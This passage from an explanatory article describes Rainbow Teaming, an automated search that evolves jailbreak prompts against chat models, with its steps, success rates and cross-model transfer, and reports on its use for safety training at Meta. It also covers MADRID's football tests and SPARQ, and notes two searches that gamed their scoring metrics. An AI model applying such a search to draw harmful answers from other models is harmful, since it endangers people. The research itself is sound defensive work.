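It can therefore reach 2 if the reference policy always scores from a position where TiZero concedes against itself. A reference policy needn't be strong overall, because doing better than TiZero from a given position is enough to show that better play was possible there. The best possible policy would do at least as well as the reference policy, so the true difference between the two values is a lower bound on TiZero's regret.

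From random positions, TiZero was slightly better than the reference policies on average. In about 90% of the positions that MADRID found, a nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time, and most of the other attempts ended without a goal. The search found high-regret positions all over the pitch, with regret as high as 1.75. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a version that kept the archive but drew every new position at random. It did almost as well at first and then fell behind, which suggests that changing known weak spots helps find worse ones.

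Videos of the worst positions revealed several kinds of mistake:

- **Own goals:** TiZero's players sometimes shot into their own net without any pressure. From the same positions, reference policies counterattacked and often scored.
- **Slow runners:** TiZero's players always sprint, and they try to block opponents instead of tackling them. In one case an opponent moved slowly past three defenders and scored.
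- **Offside:** TiZero often passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other team a free kick.
- **Poor attacks:** its players shot from narrow angles or kept the ball when a teammate had a better chance. Even the easiest built-in bot regularly made the better pass.

The percentages don't show how often TiZero would fail in a normal match. MADRID selects positions because TiZero did badly from them, and some may never come up after a normal kick-off. Chance also inflates the regret figures, because the same shot can go in or miss and the archive keeps the highest averages from only four attempts. Some positions therefore probably look worse for TiZero than they are. The recurring mistakes are stronger evidence than the exact figures, because they reveal specific habits, such as constant sprinting, that an opponent could exploit. Samvelyan and colleagues didn't retrain TiZero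 on the positions they had found. He did use the search results for retraining in Rainbow Teaming, which applies the same kind of search to language models.

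## How did he apply that search to language models, and what came of it?

Rainbow Teaming looks for prompts that draw harmful answers from a chat model, using nearly the same search that MADRID used to find starting positions from which a football-playing policy makes mistakes. Samvelyan writes in his thesis that MADRID directly inspired Rainbow Teaming and that he came up with the idea of using quality-diversity search on language models. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) presented the method in *Rainbow Teaming* in February, a month after MADRID. Samvelyan shares first authorship with Raparthy and Lupu.

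Automated attacks on language models already existed, but many produced a narrow range of prompts. A method called PAIR, for example, needs a person to write each harmful request it pursues. Methods that only maximise the success rate tend to produce many versions of one trick. A developer who wants to fix a model needs to know about many different weaknesses. Variety can also help the search, because a prompt that works for one type of crime may need only small changes to work for another.

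### From the pitch to the prompt

Each part of MADRID has a counterpart in Rainbow Teaming:

| | MADRID | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| **System under test** | TiZero, a football-playing policy | A chat model, called the target |
| **What the search varies** | The starting position of the ball and players | The wording of a prompt |
| **Cells of the archive** | Where the ball starts, and the reference policy | The type of harm, and the style of attack |
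| **Source of new candidates** | Small random shifts | A language model that rewrites stored prompts |
| **Measure of failure** | Regret, estimated with a reference policy | Harmfulness of the answer, compared by a judge model |

Samvelyan applies regret to prompts by pointing out that a safe answer always exists, even if it is only a refusal. The distance between the model's actual answer and a safe one can then serve as the regret. The analogy is imperfect because a model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would have zero regret.

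In the safety experiments, the archive has ten types of harm, such as fraud and self-harm, and ten styles of attack. That makes 100 cells with one prompt each. The search runs as follows:

1. It picks a stored prompt at random. It also picks a different cell to fill, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. The mutating model rewrites the prompt twice, first to fit the new cell's type of harm and then to fit its style. The program discards the result if it is too similar to the original.
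3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. The judge model compares this answer with the target's answer to the prompt already in the cell. It sees only the answers and picks the more harmful one. The program repeats the comparison with the order swapped, because models can favour an answer for its place in the list, and takes a majority vote.
5. The winning prompt keeps the cell.

The mutating model and the judge were both versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A run had 2,000 rounds with at least 16 prompts each, which made at least 32,000 rewrites to fill 100 cells.

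Unlike MADRID, Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell before it creates the candidate, which keeps the mutating model from skipping whole categories. But no step checks that the new prompt fits its cell. When Samvelyan and colleagues switched off the similarity filter, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike, with a measure of overlapping wording rising from 0.42 to 0.79. Effective prompts had spread across the grid under different labels, so a full archive doesn't by itself prove that the attacks are varied.

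### How often the attacks worked

The tests covered models from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. About 92% of the prompts in the final archives got Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B to give answers that GPT-4 judged unsafe. The figure was 98% for two other small models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2-chat were no safer, with success rates of at least 90%.

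These rates describe the winners of a long search, not the odds that an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. The search was also free to settle on whichever request worked in each cell. A test on JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 specific harmful behaviours, took away that freedom. Samvelyan and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts for it and had the model answer each one four times. A prompt counted as a success if any of the four answers was harmful:

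| Who decided | PAIR with the same mutating model | Rainbow Teaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard** | 14 successes, on 11 behaviours | 66 successes, on 41 behaviours |
| **JailbreakBench's own classifier** | 1 success, on 1 behaviour | 8 successes, on 7 behaviours |

Llama Guard is a Meta model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR by both counts, even though PAIR had 2,000 prompts. But fewer than 7% of Rainbow Teaming's prompts worked, and the number of successes varied by a factor of eight depending on the classifier.

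Instructions stressing safety, placed before the conversation, also lowered the success rate against the 7B version of Llama 2, from 92% to 51%. Llama 2 originally came with these instructions, but Meta had dropped them because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Many of the prompts also worked on models other than the one they were made for. On average, they succeeded half as often on another model as on their original target, though this varied widely. Prompts found with Llama 3 succeeded 66% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4o, while those found with Mistral succeeded only 1% of the time against Llama 2. An attacker could therefore search for prompts on a freely available model and try them on a closed one.

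To test whether reusing earlier prompts helps, Samvelyan and colleagues ran a version that wrote each new prompt from scratch. It had a lower success rate against Llama 2-chat 7B. A version that reused prompts only within their own cells also had a lower success rate, which suggests that carrying a prompt from one category to another helps.

They repeated the from-scratch comparison with trivia questions, looking for ones that Llama 2-chat 7B got wrong and the 70B version got right. In one example, the smaller model said the ship in *Moby-Dick* was the USS Enterprise, while the larger one correctly answered the Pequod. The full method filled 97% of the archive, compared with 90% for the version that didn't reuse earlier questions, and its questions were more varied. This experiment is the closest to MADRID, because the larger model serves as the reference policy.

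### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

All these success rates rely on a model to judge which answers are unsafe. To check the automatic verdicts, four of the paper's authors labelled 100 answers. Pairs of them agreed 83% of the time on average. They agreed with GPT-4 81% of the time and with Llama Guard 78% of the time, about as often as with each other.

This moderately supports the automatic verdicts. The human raters called about 70% of the answers unsafe, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 58% of the time. The raters also had a stake in the result, although they didn't know the success rate based on the models' verdicts. The overall totals were fairly close, as GPT-4 labelled 66% of the answers unsafe, the human raters 70% and Llama Guard 77%.

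In a separate experiment on requests for help with cyberattacks, the automatic check overstated how often the prompts succeeded. It counted every prompt in the archives as a success against all four models tested, while human experts put the success rates between 80% and 94%.

The search also needs a way to decide which of two prompts is better. The standard method compares their answers directly and keeps the prompt with the more harmful one. Samvelyan and colleagues also tried a numerical score, replacing the old prompt if Llama Guard gave the new prompt's answer a higher probability of being unsafe. The resulting archive did better than the standard method's according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4. The search had exploited the score by finding answers that Llama Guard rated as very unsafe but that were less harmful by another standard. This variant also soon stopped improving,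 because a prompt with the maximum score can't be replaced, whereas in a pairwise comparison a more harmful answer can always win.

However, the variant differed from the standard judge, Llama 2 70B, in both the model used and the kind of verdict it gave. The experiment therefore shows that this particular score could be gamed, but not how much of the difference came from comparing answers in pairs.

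### Training a model on its own failures

Samvelyan and colleagues then used the prompts to make Llama 2-chat 7B safer. They ran the search 15 times, which gave them 1,500 prompts, and set aside 300 for testing. The larger Llama 2-chat 70B wrote safe refusals to the other 1,200, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs, meaning that they trained it further on them. The results were:

| | Before | After |
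|---|---|---|
| **Success rate of the 300 test prompts (GPT-4)** | 92% | 0.3% |
| **Success rate of the 300 test prompts (Llama Guard)** | 95% | 0.7% |
| **Success rate of PAIR on JailbreakBench (Llama Guard)** | 14% | 0% |
| **Success rate of a new Rainbow Teaming search (GPT-4)** | 92% | 39% |
| **School mathematics (GSM8K)** | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| **General knowledge (MMLU)** | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The new search is more informative than the fall to 0.3%. The test prompts behind that figure came from the same procedure, aimed at the same model, as the training prompts, so the model had been trained on many similar attacks. The new search was a harder test because it could adapt to the retrained model, and it still found working prompts for 39% of the archive. That is a large improvement, but many weaknesses remain.

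PAIR, the only different method in the table, found few successful attacks at the start, so its fall to zero is weak evidence of protection against attacks in general.

Retraining reduced the model's general ability only slightly. Both test scores fell by less than one percentage point, and an automatic rating of helpfulness fell from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these measures shows how often the retrained model refused harmless requests, which is the most likely side effect of training only on refusals. Samvelyan and colleagues expected that mixing in ordinary helpful answers would restore the lost helpfulness, but they left that to later work. They also expected further rounds of searching and retraining to make the model more robust, but Samvelyan notes in the thesis that they completed only one.

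### What Meta used it for

Meta adopted Rainbow Teaming within months. The thesis describes it as a tool for evaluating and improving the safety of Llama 3 models from version 3.1 onwards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, confirms that the company used it to make training data.

Most of Llama 3's safety data came from people working for outside suppliers. Meta added machine-made adversarial prompts to improve the data's quality and coverage, and listed Rainbow Teaming as one of the techniques for producing them. Meta didn't report a separate effect for the method, so the published results don't show how much safer it made Llama 3.

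Meta also tried to reduce excessive refusals. It collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble dangerous requests but deserve a helpful answer, and trained the models on both borderline and dangerous prompts. Meta tracked how often a model broke the safety rules and how often it wrongly refused. Rainbow Teaming measures only the first.

Meta found some weaknesses that the original search didn't cover. Its human testers generally got more harmful answers from conversations over several turns, whereas Rainbow Teaming tries one prompt at a time. Meta also found that safety training in English didn't carry over easily to other languages. Samvelyan later proposed adding other languages to the archive, as well as images and other kinds of input.

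### Limits and successors

People choose the archive's categories before the search begins, so the search can miss harms that nobody thought to list. In the thesis, Samvelyan suggests an archive that adds categories as it discovers new attacks. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) removes the grid and groups prompts by their text. Nobody has to guess the categories this way, but prompts with different wording may still exploit the same weakness.

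*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) searches over named strategies instead of exact wording. Each cell then has a label that helps developers sort the attacks, but the search space is smaller. Rainbow Teaming's original archive uses fixed categories, but the paper wrongly describes the method as working over a "learned embedding space", a map of meanings that a model learns from data.

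The grid also limits the number of prompts, since each cell keeps only one. Samvelyan and colleagues had suggested storing several, and *RainbowPlus* (2025) does so. Against one model, Ministral, it produced 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. Most of that gap comes from the storage rule, because an archive with 100 single-prompt cells can't return more than 100. The more meaningful result is an average success rate of 81.1% across twelve models, 3.9 points higher than a rival method, AutoDAN-Turbo. However, RainbowPlus went back to a numerical score, so its success rates need to be checked by a separate judge.

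To address the judging problem, Samvelyan proposed using a panel of different models, or a judge that reasons step by step before deciding. He also suggested replacing the judge where possible with feedback from a real environment, such as whether code works. This would suit coding better than most questions of harm, which have no such test.

The method was also limited by how much computing power it needed. Each round took seven batches of model calls, four of them for the judge, and a full run took 14,000 batches. A run typically took about two days on Meta's cluster, where the team had access to between 128 and 256 high-end A100 chips. Samvelyan and colleagues argued that misuse was less likely because the method needed so much computing power and was poorly suited to getting one particular harmful answer. They also kept the mutating model's instructions private. The need for computing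 power has probably become less of a deterrent since then. *RainbowPlus* reports a running time of 1.45 hours, compared with 13.5 for AutoDAN-Turbo.

Other researchers have kept the general approach but changed what it produces. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025), for example, is designed to generate a varied set of attackers. Most of these projects still use an automatic judge to measure success.

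### SPARQ: searching for useful mathematics problems

At Google DeepMind, Samvelyan helped test his idea of letting models make their own training problems, in this case in mathematics. In *SPARQ*, Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025) had one language model write new problems by altering existing ones, and trained a second model on the results. The second model was Gemma-2-9b, a small Google model that they had first fine-tuned on 7,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection.

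A good training problem should be hard for the student but not impossible. The student therefore attempted each new problem 16 times, and the share of attempts that matched the intended answer gave the problem's solve rate. The quality score was:

Quality = 1 − solve rate, if the solve rate is between 0.1 and 0.9; otherwise 0

This resembles the regret that MAESTRO used to choose game levels, because impossible and already mastered problems both score zero. The student then trained on its own successful solutions to the problems that passed.

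Havrilla and colleagues compared several ways of generating problems. The simplest only altered the original 7,500 problems. The quality-diversity method grouped problems by the skills they required, such as algebra combined with the pigeonhole principle, kept the highest-scoring problems in each group, and then altered those, much as Rainbow Teaming builds on earlier prompts.

The simplest version worked best, raising the student's score on the MATH test from 38% to 47%, while the quality-diversity version reached 44%. That version produced more varied problems, with about 3,000 combinations of skills in its training data compared with 2,000, but it also exploited a flaw in the quality score. The score doesn't distinguish between problems the student fails because they are hard and problems it fails because the intended answer is wrong. When the researchers checked the answers with a stronger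 model, they found that the harder problems were more likely to be faulty. A search that keeps building on high-scoring problems therefore tends to accumulate faulty ones.

Variety was more useful at a later stage, when selecting training data. Havrilla and colleagues took the problems from the simplest method and compared different ways of selecting training sets of equal size. Selecting for both difficulty and variety gave the best results at nearly every size. With about 32,000 examples, the student reached 45.5%, close to the 47% it had reached with 500,000. On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the student solved 25% of the problems after training on a varied set and 19% after training on a random one, with 96 attempts allowed per problem.

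In these experiments, a larger model with 27 billion parameters wrote the problems. When the 9-billion-parameter model wrote its own, its score still rose by a relative 20%, so a model can improve by training on problems it wrote itself. The 9-billion-parameter model improved less when an even smaller model wrote the problems.

Rocktäschel's company, Recursive Superintelligence, promises a much more ambitious version of this, but that promise is partly a pitch to investors. SPARQ's self-improvement result comes from one round of training that started from problems people had written. It doesn't show whether the gains would continue over many rounds.
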